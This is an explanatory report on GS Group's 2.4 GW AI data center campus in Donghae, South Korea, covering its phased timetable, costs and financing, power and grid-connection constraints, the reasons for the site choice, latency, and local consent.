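# Power supply and site choice for GS Group's Donghae AI data center campus

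## The project, its timetable and the electricity figures behind it

GS Group is building an AI data center campus in Donghae, a port city on the east coast of Gangwon Province in South Korea. GS is one of the country's large family-controlled business groups, with companies in oil refining, power generation, construction and retail. A data center houses computer servers and the transformers, batteries and cooling machinery that keep them running. In an AI data center, most racks hold graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. GPUs draw so much electricity that developers now usually describe these sites by their power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, equal to 1,000 MW). GS plans 2.4 GW at Donghae, compared with a capacity of about 1.4 GW for each of South Korea's newest nuclear reactors.

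### What GS began on 28 November

GS broke ground on the campus on 28 November 2026 at the Bukpyeong No. 2 General Industrial Complex, with President Lee Jae Myung attending. The developer is GS AI Infra, which the group set up for the project on 11 June, according to *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점"* (장, 2026). The campus is part of the three industrial "megaprojects" that the president presented on 29 June, which are described for the presidential office in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026). *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 시동… GS, 1.2GW 동해센터 첫삽* (박, 2026) reports that it is the first gigawatt-class data center in the megaprojects to start construction.

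The plan has two phases of 1.2 GW each. Phase one consists of 700 MW on the main site in the industrial complex and 500 MW on additional land. GS intends to finish the first 100 MW in the second quarter of 2028 and the rest of phase one in stages by 2029. Phase two would follow in 2030, according to the Seoul Economic Daily, as cited in Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026). This date is less well supported than the others because Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Reportedly in Talks to Anchor GS's 2.4 GW Donghae Data Center* (2026), published two days later, said its sources gave no announced date for phase two.

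The ceremony was for phase one, but construction has begun only on the 100 MW block, which already has its building and power permits, according to Voltgrid News, again citing the Seoul Economic Daily. Even that block is large by Korean standards. Naver, the country's main search company, hopes to have 200 MW of AI infrastructure at its Sejong data center by 2028, according to Han (2026), in *Future Survival at Stake… GS Holdings Joins Naver in All-Out Effort*. Phase one at Donghae would have six times that capacity.

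GS has also signed memoranda of understanding with LS Electric, POSCO, LG Uplus and Honeywell Technologies, covering equipment supply and the design and operation of the data center. Such memoranda normally record an intention to work together and do not oblige anyone to deliver equipment by a given date.

### Where the reports disagree

The completion date for phase one has slipped from 2028 to 2029. At the end of June, Han gave 2028 for the first 1.2 GW and 2029 for the full 2.4 GW. w.media's *Gangwon and GS sign agreement for 2.4 GW AI data center campus* (2026) reports the same years in the agreement GS signed in July with Gangwon Province and the city of Donghae. In mid-September, *정유·발전 넘어 AI로···GS, 15조 데이터센터 승부수* (김, 2026) still gave 2028 for phase one. By the groundbreaking ten weeks later, only the first block, of 100 MW, was firmly scheduled for 2028, with the other 1,100 MW of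 phase one to follow in stages by 2029.

Industry directories still list the old timetable. Baxtel's *GS AI Infra* gives December 2028 for phase one and 2029 for phase two, and Data Center Map's *GS Donghae AI Data Center* also has the whole 2.4 GW in place by 2029. Some outlets date the first block to the first half of 2028 and others to the second quarter, which is consistent because the second quarter falls within the first half.

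Reports differ on the size of the site. In July w.media put it at 231,000 square metres. 장 puts the main site at about 80,000 pyeong (a Korean unit of roughly 3.3 square metres), or about 264,000 square metres. The July figure is almost exactly 70,000 pyeong, 10,000 fewer. GS may have added a plot between July and November, or one of the figures may be loosely rounded, but neither report explains the difference. The directories repeat the July figure, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

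More importantly, the July reports put the entire 2.4 GW on 231,000 square metres, while in November the slightly larger area was to hold only 700 MW. At that density the full campus would need about 900,000 square metres, though taller buildings or denser racks could reduce this. 장 does not give the size or location of the additional land for the other 500 MW of phase one, or any location for phase two. On the November account, 1.7 GW of the planned 2.4 GW has no identified plot.

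### Three cost figures and who is to pay

Reports about Donghae give figures of 15, 30 and 120 trillion won, sometimes without distinguishing between them. The 15 trillion won covers construction of phase one, and the 30 trillion won covers the facilities of both phases. The 120 trillion won is an upper estimate that also includes GPUs, memory and other equipment; The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026) converts it to about $90 billion. Construction comes to about 12.5 billion won per megawatt, and at the upper estimate equipment would account for three quarters of the total.

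GS intends to fund phase one with 3 trillion won of equity, 20 percent of the total, and 12 trillion won of project finance, 김 reported in September. Project finance loans are repaid from the project's own income, in this case rent, so lenders will want to see a tenant before they commit.

On 30 November the Korea Economic Daily reported that Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, was negotiating to become the campus's anchor tenant. The next day 윤 (2026), in *[특징주] GS, 앤트로픽 동해 AI 데이터센터 임차 협의에 6%↑* described the talks as having reached a letter of intent with exclusive negotiating rights. Voltgrid News treats the letter as unproven because the later text of the original story mentions only that the parties are close to signing. Neither company had confirmed the talks when Voltgrid News wrote, and no report gave the number of megawatts under discussion. The later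 blocks may lack money without a lease, and nobody outside the talks can tell how fast electricity demand would grow until the lease's size is known.

### Power, energy and capacity factor

Power, measured here in gigawatts (GW), is the rate at which electricity flows, and energy, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the amount that flows over a period. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year (8,760 hours). At full draw, the first block would use 0.88 TWh a year, phase one 10.5 TWh and the whole campus 21 TWh. KEPCO (Korea Electric Power Corporation), the state-controlled utility, sells roughly 550 TWh a year nationwide, so the full campus would add nearly 4 percent. Actual consumption would be somewhat lower because servers do not all run at their limit all the time.

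Wires, transformers and substations have to be big enough for the highest power the campus will ever draw, even if it reaches that level for only an hour a year. Fuel use, electricity bills and emissions depend on the total energy it uses over time.

Power stations are measured in the same two ways. A station's capacity is the most it can produce at one moment, and its capacity factor is its actual output over a period as a share of what it could have produced at full capacity. The coal-fired Bukpyeong plant in Donghae, which a GS affiliate runs, has a capacity of 1.19 GW, nearly the same as phase one's 1.2 GW. But w.media reported in July that the plant was running at 30 percent because it lacked transmission lines. If that holds as a yearly average, the plant produces about 3.1 TWh a year, less than a third of what phase one would use at full draw. Voltgrid News compares the two capacities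 and rightly warns that the comparison is only of size and does not describe a supply arrangement.

The gap is even wider for solar power. Korean solar farms have a capacity factor of about 15 percent, so matching 1.2 GW of constant demand over a year would take around 8 GW of panels, and the campus would still need another source at night.

### What the 1.2 GW might measure

Several power figures can describe a data center's size. IT load is the power the servers alone draw. The whole site draws more from the grid because it also needs power for cooling and lighting, and some is lost in transformers and batteries. Contract power is the maximum demand the customer agrees with the utility, and it has to cover the whole site, usually with a margin. Developers also sometimes quote the capacity of their uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery equipment that powers the servers during the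 first moments of a power cut.

It is not clear whether GS's figures of 100 MW, 1.2 GW and 2.4 GW refer to grid intake, IT load or UPS capacity. Voltgrid News reports that GS AI Infra describes them in its own listing as plan-scale values and does not define them as any of the three. Data Center Map gives the two larger figures, also without defining them.

A data center in Hanam, just outside Seoul, gives an idea of how far grid intake and IT load can differ. The Macquarie Korea Infrastructure Fund, an investor in the center, lists a total capacity of 40 MW and a target IT load of 25.44 MW, so the servers account for about 64 percent of the total. The table below applies that ratio to Donghae, taking the announced figure first as grid intake and then as IT load.

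| Announced figure | IT load, if the figure is grid intake | Grid intake, if the figure is IT load | Yearly energy at full draw, first reading | Yearly energy at full draw, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW (first block) | 64 MW | 157 MW | 0.9 TWh | 1.4 TWh |
| 1.2 GW (phase one) | 763 MW | 1,887 MW | 10.5 TWh | 16.5 TWh |
| 2.4 GW (full campus) | 1,526 MW | 3,774 MW | 21.0 TWh | 33.1 TWh |

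The two readings for phase one differ by almost 700 MW, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Hanam ratio probably overstates the difference, because its total may include spare capacity that the site never draws, and a new building with efficient liquid cooling can keep non-server power use to perhaps a fifth of the IT load. Even at that level, 1.2 GW of servers would need about 1.44 GW from the grid, and the extra 240 MW is more than twice the size of the first block. Until GS publishes its contract power, it is safer to treat 1.2 GW as the minimum that phase one could require from the grid when full.

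### How electricity reaches a large user in South Korea

Six generating companies owned by KEPCO produce most of Korea's electricity, and one of them runs the nuclear stations. Private companies, including GS, produce much of the rest, mainly from gas and coal plants and a growing number of solar and wind farms.

Generators sell into a wholesale market run by the Korea Power Exchange. The exchange forecasts demand for each hour of the following day and ranks the available stations by running cost, which for most of them is mainly fuel. A committee assesses these costs, whereas in many other countries generators name their own prices. The exchange schedules the cheapest stations first and adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The running cost of the last station needed sets the basic price for that hour. Generators also receive payments for keeping capacity available.

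KEPCO buys nearly all of this electricity and resells it to homes and businesses at government-controlled tariffs. A large customer pays a charge for each kilowatt of demand, regardless of how much energy it uses, and a further charge for each kilowatt-hour, which varies by season and time of day. A developer who contracts for far more power than the servers will need therefore pays for the excess. The law also lets some customers buy from a generator under a power purchase agreement (PPA), but the electricity normally still travels over KEPCO's network.

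Transformers at the power station raise the voltage, because high voltage loses less energy over distance, and KEPCO's main lines carry the power at 154, 345 or 765 kilovolts. Substations connect the lines and lower the voltage again. Households receive power after several of these reductions, while a steelworks, a chip factory or a 100 MW data center connects at a much higher voltage, through a line from a KEPCO substation to transformers on its own land. For the Donghae campus, GS has designed an underground line from the Bukpyeong substation.

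If the cheapest power stations are all in one region and the lines out of it are full, the exchange has to hold some of them back and run more expensive ones elsewhere. Engineers call this a transmission constraint. It can leave a cheap, working station idle. A new customer on the same side of the bottleneck could use the power that the lines cannot carry out.

However, a power station's neighbours draw their electricity from the common grid like everyone else, unless someone builds a private line and the law allows its use. Baxtel states that the campus will take its power directly from the Bukpyeong plant, but cites no contract or permit. None of the reports that Voltgrid News reviewed at the groundbreaking named a power source, a supply arrangement with the utility or the transmission work that would deliver 100 MW in 2028 and 1.2 GW a year later.

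### What GS has to secure

When the government set up a task force for the data center megaprojects in July, it counted land, power, water and financing among the main bottlenecks, according to Kim (2026), in *Government Task Force Launched to Support AI Data Center Mega-Projects*. "Power" in that list stands for several things, which different bodies control and which GS could obtain at different times. Leaving aside money and tenants, the campus needs:

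1. **A site** with room for every block, including the additional land for 500 MW of phase one and the land for phase two.
2. **Generation** that can deliver some 10.5 TWh a year for phase one at full draw, at all hours, over lines that are free to carry it.
3. **A purchase contract**, either on KEPCO's standard tariff or under a PPA that the law permits for this kind of generator and customer.
4. **A grid connection** with lines and substation capacity for the full contract power, and a backup supply for the hours when the connection fails.
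5. **Permits**, above all the power system impact assessment, which a large new user must pass before KEPCO connects it, and a building permit for each block. GS had finished the assessment for phase one by mid-September, as 김 reported, and the first block has its building permit. The reports mention no building permit for the later blocks and no assessment for phase two.
6. **Cooling**, with enough water or seawater to carry off the heat, since nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and on terms that the people living nearby will accept.

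## Why GS chose Donghae instead of the Seoul area

GS has given only a short explanation for its choice of site. 장 reports that it chose the Bukpyeong No. 2 complex for its power supply, transport access and the chance of securing a large plot. 배 (2026), in *전국 첫 기가와트급 '동해 GS AI데이터센터' 착공*, adds that GS valued the generating base on the Gangwon coast and the option of seawater cooling. Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026) also cites the region's abundant generation. All three reports appeared within two days of the groundbreaking and probably rest on the same company statement, so they do not confirm one another.

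Power is the reason that distinguishes the east coast from other locations, and the other reasons are weaker. The plot in the complex has room for less than a third of the planned campus, and seawater cooling is only an option that GS may study. Donghae has an expressway, high-speed trains to Seoul and a port that could help with transformers weighing a hundred tonnes or more, but many Korean industrial towns have the same.

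GS has not published a comparison with other locations. The table below compares Donghae with a capital-region site for a campus of this size.

| Criterion | Donghae | A site in the capital region |
|---|---|---|
| Available power | Large power stations nearby, with too few lines to carry their output away | Relies on power from other regions |
| Land | One large plot for 700 MW; no identified land for the rest | Small, expensive plots and tall buildings |
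| Time to connection | First 100 MW due in 2028 | Little prospect of a gigawatt before the 2030s |
| Cooling | Sea close by | Sea only on the western edge |
| Fibre and latency | About 3 milliseconds to Seoul and back | Well under 1 millisecond |
| Staff | Small local workforce | Most of the country's software and network engineers |
| Closeness to customers | Few large customers nearby | Most corporate head offices |
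| Local consent | Province and city in favour, residents with open questions | Organised opposition in several cities |

### Connecting a gigawatt near Seoul

The capital region uses about 40 percent of the country's electricity and has more than 70 percent of its data centers. The lawmaker Lee Hae-min gave these figures at a National Assembly forum in January 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Data Centers Should Be Attracted to Non-Metropolitan Regions*. The region generates less electricity than it uses and brings in the rest over long transmission lines. A 40 percent share of national sales means an average demand of about 25 GW. Building phase one there would raise that demand by nearly 5 percent, all at one place on the network.

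Grid operators can't load their lines to the physical limit, because the system has to keep working if any major line suddenly fails. A new customer in Gyeonggi therefore needs either enough spare capacity on the remaining lines after such a failure, or a new power station on the Seoul side of the bottleneck.

Park Jong-bae, a professor of electrical engineering at Konkuk University, told the forum that a shortage of power lines makes new permits in the Seoul area almost impossible in the short term, Digital Today reports. Park would steer AI data centers to other regions for now and back to the capital region after 2030, once there are more lines. That date may slip because, as Park also pointed out, lines into the region face local opposition, difficult talks with local governments, compensation disputes and complicated permits.

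Cho Dae-geun, a law-firm adviser who spoke at the same forum, said a developer can build an AI data center in one to two years, but expanding the grid can take up to ten. If both started in late 2026, the data center could be ready in 2028 and still have no electricity in 2036.

Lee and the data center operators at the forum were not neutral. Lee had introduced a bill the day before to promote AI data centers, with special terms for those outside the capital region, and the operators came to ask for looser rules. But the size of current projects near Seoul fits what Park said. KT Cloud is developing 50 MW in Incheon and expects to finish in early 2030, according to Baxtel's news list. In Bucheon, just west of Seoul, the builder Dongyang is building an AI data center with a total capacity of 9.8 MW, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Eugene Group's Dongyang Breaks Ground on AI Data Center*.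 That is just under the 10 MW threshold at which new users must undergo the power system impact assessment, which is stricter near Seoul. Phase one at Donghae would have 24 times the capacity of KT Cloud's site and about 120 times that of Dongyang's.

Developers are still building near Seoul, at least where the project is small. Incheon may be easier than the rest of the region because it has large power stations. But none of this offers a way to connect 1.2 GW by 2029, so GS was in effect choosing among provincial sites. Park listed four areas with surplus generation: Honam in the south-west, Yeongnam in the south-east, Chungcheong in the centre, and Gangwon. Power alone doesn't explain why GS picked Gangwon.

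### What GS already had in Donghae

The Bukpyeong coal plant in Donghae, which a GS affiliate runs, is underused and could generate more if the area gained a large new customer. GS might therefore sell more electricity from a plant it has already paid for, in addition to getting the site and a tenant's rent as a developer without a power station there would.

GS would have to share that gain because it is not the plant's only owner. Global Energy Monitor's *Bukpyung power station*, an entry in the research group's database of coal plants, describes the project as a joint venture between STX Energy, which held 51 percent, and Korea East-West Power, one of KEPCO's generating companies. GS E&R, GS Group's energy company, bought STX Energy in 2014. The entry's ownership table does not fit its account of the purchase, since the table lists Korea East-West Power and ST International but not GS.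 Korea East-West Power is an owner in both versions.

GS E&C, the group's builder, also hopes to use the Donghae project to move beyond contracting into developing and operating data centers, according to *GS건설, 데이터센터가 새 성장축···'동해 프로젝트' 수혜 기대* (박, 2026). GS can therefore earn money from the campus as developer, builder, operator and possibly power supplier. It could fill the first three roles anywhere in the country, but only a few sites are next to a GS power station.

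When the coal plant went ahead, the local community expected a finished industrial complex, Bukpyeong No. 2, to come with it. Critics later accused GS Donghae Electric Power, the affiliate that runs the plant, of failing to complete the complex as promised. Global Energy Monitor dates the accusation to 2021, although the news article it cites is from June 2020. According to the same entry, civic groups also objected to the company's request to recover its investment costs for a plant that had added to the dust around Donghae's port.

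GS has not named this dispute as a reason for choosing the site. It probably played a part, though, because the campus brings a very large investor to a complex that the affiliate was accused of neglecting. The dispute also gives residents a reason to ask for firm commitments this time.

The reports on the groundbreaking do not say who owns the land or how much of the complex was occupied beforehand. Enough of the complex was vacant or could be cleared to fit GS's main site. The first block has a building permit. Korean building law generally requires applicants to show that they own the land or have a right to use it, so GS has probably secured the land for the first 100 MW. The permit does not indicate whether GS has secured the additional land for 500 MW or the land for phase two.

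According to 배, the authorities had to change the complex's basic management plan before construction could start. In Korean industrial complexes, this plan sets out which industries may take plots, so the change suggests that the complex was not meant for data centers.

Gangwon Province moved quickly to support the project. The first document Woo Sang-ho signed as governor concerned a data center task force. In the July agreement, the province also took responsibility for supplying the site with water and electricity, w.media reports. By late September, Woo was inspecting the site and expected the permits to be complete in October, according to 함 (2026), in *우상호, 강원 ‘120조 메가프로젝트’ 동해 AI데이터센터 현장 점검..연내 착공 확인*. Construction began less than five months after the agreement. 배 credits the governor's determination for this, in an article that relies heavily on the province's own account, but the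 dates themselves are not in doubt. Gangwon had good reason to hurry because it had little other AI industry, and Woo now hopes to attract more data centers to Chuncheon, Wonju, Gangneung and Samcheok.

### Why operators still prefer Seoul

Data centers are concentrated around Seoul partly because most of the companies that rent space in them have their head offices in the region. In a colocation center, where customers install their own servers in a rented hall, a customer's engineers may have to visit at short notice to replace a part. They can reach Bucheon or Incheon from central Seoul within an hour or so, while the train to Donghae takes about two and a half hours.

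Korea's main internet exchange points, where carriers and content companies pass traffic to one another, are also in and around Seoul. A data center near them can choose among many carriers and reach most Korean users over short routes. Lenders also find a building in the capital region easier to value, because other tenants are looking for space if one leaves. Donghae has no comparable market, so if a single company rented most of phase one and then left, GS would have few local customers to replace it. Voltgrid News noted that GS had not named a tenant as of the groundbreaking.

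How much that drawback matters depends on who the customers are. President Lee said at the groundbreaking that the campus could help attract early investment from global companies, according to The Korea Times. A foreign AI developer that rents several hundred megawatts cares about the price and delivery date of the power, and would post its own technicians at the site. Its users may be in Tokyo, Singapore or California, and which side of Korea the servers are on makes almost no difference to them.

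### The delay between Donghae and Seoul

Latency is the time data takes to travel between two points. Engineers usually measure the round trip, from when the user sends a request to when the first part of the reply arrives, minus the server's processing time.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each kilometre of fibre thus takes 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) in each direction, and 100 km adds 1 millisecond to a round trip. By the coordinates that Global Energy Monitor gives for the Bukpyeong plant, the site is about 190 km from central Seoul in a straight line. The shortest conceivable round trip is therefore:

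2 × 190 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 1.9 milliseconds

Cables follow roads and railways, and between Seoul and Donghae they cross the Taebaek mountains. If the route is 1.3 to 1.6 times the straight line, it is about 250 to 300 km long and the round trip takes 2.5 to 3 milliseconds. Switches and routers add a little more. For a data center within the capital region, at the end of 30 km of fibre, the round trip would take 0.3 milliseconds, so Donghae is slower by roughly 3 milliseconds.

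A campus like this also needs a second cable on a separate route, in case a digger or a landslide cuts the first. A detour through Daegu, in the south-east, might be 600 km long, which would double the delay to 6 milliseconds until the fault was fixed. GS has not described the fibre routes, but one of its partners, the national telecoms carrier LG Uplus, could provide them.

### Which workloads tolerate the distance

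Training a model is the easiest work to do far from Seoul. Thousands of GPUs work on the same model and continually exchange results, so they have to be close to each other, but the users can be anywhere. Moving one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data to the site takes about 22 hours on a link of 100 gigabits per second. That time depends on how much data the fibre can carry, and the extra 3 milliseconds of delay are irrelevant.

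Training makes the location of GS's additional land more important, and a tenant that wants one very large cluster will ask where it is. If the 500 MW site is 10 km of fibre from the main one, a round trip between them will take 0.1 milliseconds, many times longer than between racks in one building. Engineers can divide a training job between two such sites, but they have to plan for the slower link.

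Batch inference also suits Donghae. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and in batch work the requests wait in a queue. A company that has a million documents translated overnight will not notice the slight network delay from using servers outside the Seoul area.

The case for Donghae is less obvious for interactive services, but the added delay is small there too. A chatbot usually takes a few hundred milliseconds to start its answer, and an additional 3 milliseconds would lengthen a 300-millisecond wait by 1 percent. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling on other software repeatedly, accumulate more delay. An agent in Donghae that queried a database in Seoul 1,000 times in succession would lose about 3 seconds, which is tolerable in a task that lasts several minutes or hours.

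The distance from Seoul is an obstacle for some conventional computing. Banks often keep two copies of a database identical by making every transaction wait until the second site has confirmed it. With one copy in Seoul and the other in Donghae, a program that writes one record after another could complete at most about 330 a second, compared with more than 3,000 if the copies were 30 km apart. High-speed share trading, where firms compete over microseconds, is not feasible at this distance. Distance is also a problem for cloud companies, which group data centers so that one can take over from another immediately. Amazon Web Services keeps the sites in such a group within 100 km of each other, and Donghae is nearly twice that far from Seoul.

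Latency is a good reason to keep banking systems and general cloud services near Seoul, but an AI campus does not need that business, and latency is a weak reason to keep GPUs there. Donghae's more serious disadvantage is the loss of nearby customers and engineers.

### Staff and local consent

Donghae has fewer than 90,000 inhabitants, and Korean technology companies have long found it hard to recruit software engineers even a short way south of the capital. But a data center needs few software engineers for its size, and the tenant's model developers can stay in Seoul or San Francisco. 장 reports that GS estimates phase one will require about 1,000 people, directly and indirectly, once it is running. That is fewer than one per megawatt, and many of them will be electricians, cooling technicians, guards and cleaners.

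GS still has to find or train the technicians. According to 배, Kangwon National University, Hallym University and Catholic Kwandong University are to run data center courses, and GS specialists are to help design the curriculum and supervise practical work. GS would give local people priority for operating jobs and hire at least a minimum share of workers locally for certain construction jobs. 배 gives no figure for that share.

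At a public briefing on 20 November, GS presented its construction stages and its measures against noise and electromagnetic fields. People in the audience asked for environmental checks and more definite plans for local employment (이, 2026, *동해 GS AI데이터센터 설명회…주민들 "환경 검증·지역 고용 구체화해야"*). Two weeks earlier, Democratic Party members of the city council had arranged an expert lecture that covered possible low-frequency noise and local warming from air-cooled equipment (이, 2026, *동해 AI데이터센터 경제효과는…열섬·저주파 소음 검증 과제*).

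The November briefing took place eight days before the groundbreaking and after the date by which the governor had expected all permits to be complete. By then residents could still influence how GS built the campus, but they had little say in whether it came to Donghae. After hearing their views, GS rerouted the underground power cable around the area of the Bukpyeong five-day market, a traditional market held every fifth day.

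Opposition has gone further near Seoul, where residents of Goyang, Gimpo and other cities in Gyeonggi have fought data centers over the same worries about noise and electromagnetic fields. An industrial complex beside a coal plant has fewer close neighbors than a plot among apartment blocks, and the province and the city both want the project. That makes consent for 100 MW easier to get in Donghae, but residents may judge 1.2 GW differently once they have lived beside the first 100 MW.

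### Other data centers beside power stations

Another Korean group, SK, chose to build a data center near power plants before GS did. SK and Amazon Web Services began building an AI data center in Ulsan, on the south-east coast, on 29 August 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK Group breaks ground on AI-only data center in Ulsan* (2025) describes it as the country's largest AI-only data center outside the Seoul area. SK planned about 100 MW there, close to gas-fired plants that its affiliates run. The logic is much the same as at Donghae, and the first stage is about the same size.

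Ulsan is about 300 km from Seoul, over 100 km farther than Donghae. Amazon's willingness to go there suggests more strongly than any calculation could that a large cloud company will accept the distance for AI work, but it does not prove that tenants will take twelve times as much capacity in a smaller city.

Other groups have started from land they already had. According to Baxtel's news list, Samsung SDS broke ground in November on a 60 MW center at a former Samsung Electronics factory in Gumi, in the south-east. *GS그룹, 동해에 120조원 규모 AI 인프라 착공···1.2GW 데이터센터 첫 삽* (유, 2026) reports that one declared aim of the Donghae project is also to move data centers out of the capital region, but in practice each group has chosen a site where its own property made the move cheaper.

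장 reports that GS intends to repeat the approach on other land it owns and on new sites. It has proposed a campus at Dangjin, on the west coast, where its affiliate GS EPS runs gas-fired power stations. Dangjin is less than half as far from Seoul as Donghae, so engineers and customers could reach it more easily. If GS also builds there, it will have to attract tenants to Donghae through the price of the power and how early it can be delivered.

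## The Bukpyeong coal plant and the shortage of lines out of the east coast

The best argument for early power at Donghae is that the Bukpyeong coal plant could produce far more than it does. The plant has two units of 595 MW each. According to Global Energy Monitor, the first began commercial operation in March 2017 and the second in August 2017. Construction had stalled in 2016 when a contractor got into financial trouble, and the project ended up 24 percent over budget. Lenders put at least 1.6 trillion won into it. The plant is planned to close in 2047, so the owners have two decades left to earn that money back and good reason to look for a large customer nearby.

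### A plant running at 30 percent

The 30 percent figure comes from a July article in the trade publication w.media, which referred to GS's "existing power infrastructure" near the site but did not name the plant. Bukpyeong is the obvious candidate. The article draws on a press release from Gangwon Province, which wants the campus, and does not say what period the figure covers. A yearly capacity factor from the company's accounts or the power exchange would be much better evidence. If the plant ran at 40 percent of capacity instead of 30, its idle capacity would be a seventh smaller.

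Apart from the shortage of lines, Korean coal plants have also faced a government cap on output, set at 80 percent of capacity at certain times to limit fine dust. In March 2026 the government relaxed the cap for days with little dust, according to the brokers' note *노후 석탄 폐지 일정 연기 가능성* (유 and 성, 2026). Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had been blocked, and the government wanted nuclear and coal stations to run more so that the country would burn less liquefied natural gas.

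The shortage of lines is therefore a more convincing explanation for Bukpyeong's low output. The government was asking for more coal power in the spring of 2026, but a few months later the plant was reportedly still at 30 percent, even though it was in working order. *Regional dynamics drive South Korea's power market shift* (Won, 2026) says that delays to new lines have already forced thermal power stations across the east coast, especially coal stations, to cut output.

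### How the bottleneck works

The stretch of coast from Gangneung to Uljin, about 100 km long, has one of the largest groups of power stations in the country. The main ones are:

| Station | Location | Fuel | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanul and Shin Hanul (eight reactors) | Uljin | Nuclear | 8.7 GW |
| Samcheok Blue | Samcheok | Coal | 2.1 GW |
| Gangneung Anin | Gangneung | Coal | 2.1 GW |
| Samcheok Green | Samcheok | Coal | 2.0 GW |
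| Bukpyeong | Donghae | Coal | 1.2 GW |
| Donghae | Donghae | Coal | 0.4 GW |
| Total | | | 16.5 GW |

The lines out of the area can safely carry about 11 GW. That figure dates from before 2026, but it has probably changed little because the large line meant to raise it is still under construction. Towns, cement works and other factories on the coast use perhaps another 1 GW. When every power station is available, about 4 GW of capacity therefore cannot be used.

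The 11 GW limit is well below what the wires could physically carry. The most important route, a 765-kilovolt line towards the capital region, has two circuits on the same towers, so a lightning strike, landslide or wildfire can knock out both at once. In March 2022, a fire near Uljin came close enough to the Hanul station that its operators reduced the output of several reactors.

If both circuits fail, the power they were carrying shifts within a fraction of a second to the remaining, weaker lines. The turbines on the coast still receive the same amount of steam but can no longer deliver all their electricity, so they speed up. All generators on an alternating-current network have to turn in step. If the coastal ones get too far ahead, safety equipment disconnects them, and the country loses several gigawatts at once. Grid operators therefore limit the flow in advance to a level the remaining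 lines could handle. They can allow a little more by fitting automatic switches that shut down selected generators as soon as the circuits fail.

Fuel costs largely determine which stations must cut output when the lines are full. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), a guide to Korean energy law, describes a wholesale market that takes the generator with the lowest variable cost first. Nuclear fuel is much cheaper than coal per unit of electricity, so the reactors use the lines first and the coal stations share the remaining capacity. Among the coal stations, those with cheaper fuel or higher efficiency come first.

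The coal stations' share therefore depends on how much the reactors are running. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported that Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs the reactors, aimed to raise utilisation across its reactors nationwide from 84.6 percent in 2025 to 89 percent in 2026. The same rise at Uljin would add an average of almost 0.4 GW of nuclear power to the lines and displace the same amount of coal power. Bukpyeong can probably sell the most power when a reactor is shut down for refuelling.

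The same ranking determines which station gains from a new customer on the coast. If the campus draws 100 MW, the exchange would assign the extra production to the cheapest station it had been holding back, which might be in Samcheok or Gangneung rather than Bukpyeong.

### The HVDC line to the capital region

KEPCO's remedy is a high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) line from Uljin across the mountains of Gangwon to the edge of the capital region. Converter stations change alternating current to direct current at the sending end and back again at the receiving end. Operators can directly set how much power flows on the line, whereas power on an alternating-current network spreads over all available routes. The new line would carry nuclear power away from Uljin, which would free capacity on the old lines for coal power from Donghae.

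The first of the project's two stages ends at Singapyeong, north-east of Seoul, and the second ends at the Dong-Seoul substation in Hanam, on the city's eastern border. Sources usually give each stage a capacity of 4 GW, or 8 GW in total, but Windtech International describes the second stage as part of a larger 4 GW link. The 8 GW total is more likely, because the government's construction notice for the first stage lists towers that carry two pairs of direct-current conductors.

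That notice, *전원개발사업 실시계획 승인(변경)* (2026), from the climate and energy ministry (기후에너지환경부), is the most authoritative recent source on the timetable. It divides the line to Singapyeong into 11 sections, with a total length of about 225 km and 435 towers. Only about 5 km runs underground. On 1 July 2026, the day after the deadline for nine of the sections had passed, the ministry extended it by 18 months. It also extended the deadline for the other two by six months, so all 11 are now due in December 2027.

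*Innovating for Tomorrow's Energy Landscape* (Kim, 2025) gives December 2019 as the line's original completion date. The line is thus eight years behind schedule, and KEPCO lost most of that time before construction began. The Asia Business Daily reported in July 2024 that planning began in 2008 and construction in 2023, and that the ministry had approved all the sections by February 2024. The government was then still aiming to complete the line in 2026.

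Local opposition accounts for much of the delay. KEPCO had to deal with 79 villages, roughly one for every three or four kilometres of route, according to 이데일리's *인허가 단축만 강조한 특별법…"우리 동네 안돼" 주민 반발엔 속수무책* (2026). 이 (2026), in *전자파 공포가 멈춰 세운 송전탑, 근거는 '2B등급'뿐*, reports that the line took 88 months to reach construction and links the resistance to fear of electromagnetic fields. Opponents point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer lists low-frequency magnetic fields as possibly carcinogenic (group 2B). 이 explains that the category reflects how likely it is that a hazard exists and does not measure its size. The category applies to the alternating fields around ordinary power lines. A direct-current line produces a steady field, which the agency has found too little evidence to classify, although the converter stations at either end contain alternating-current equipment.

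### The converter station in Hanam

The second stage has had more trouble at its end point than along its route. KEPCO wants to add converters to the Dong-Seoul substation, which is close to the apartment blocks of Hanam's Gamil district. The city refused permission in August 2024, but KEPCO won its appeal that December. 서울신문's *동해안~ 수도권 ‘4.6조원 전력길’ 마지막 관문서 막히나* (2026) reports that 15 rounds of talks had failed by the beginning of November 2026 and that the government was considering whether to force the project through under a special grid law. It puts the cost of the whole project at 4.6 trillion won.

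Three weeks later, after 17 rounds of talks, the residents' representatives accepted a plan to run safety checks alongside construction (김, 2026, *2년째 멈춘 동서울변환소 증설 시동…17차례 협의 끝 합의안 마련*). The climate ministry announced the agreement on 25 November, three days before GS broke ground in Donghae (최, 2026, *하남시 감일지구 동서울변환소 결국 합의…막혔던 전력망 '숨통'*). The agreement removes the biggest known obstacle, but a bad safety check result could still reopen the dispute.

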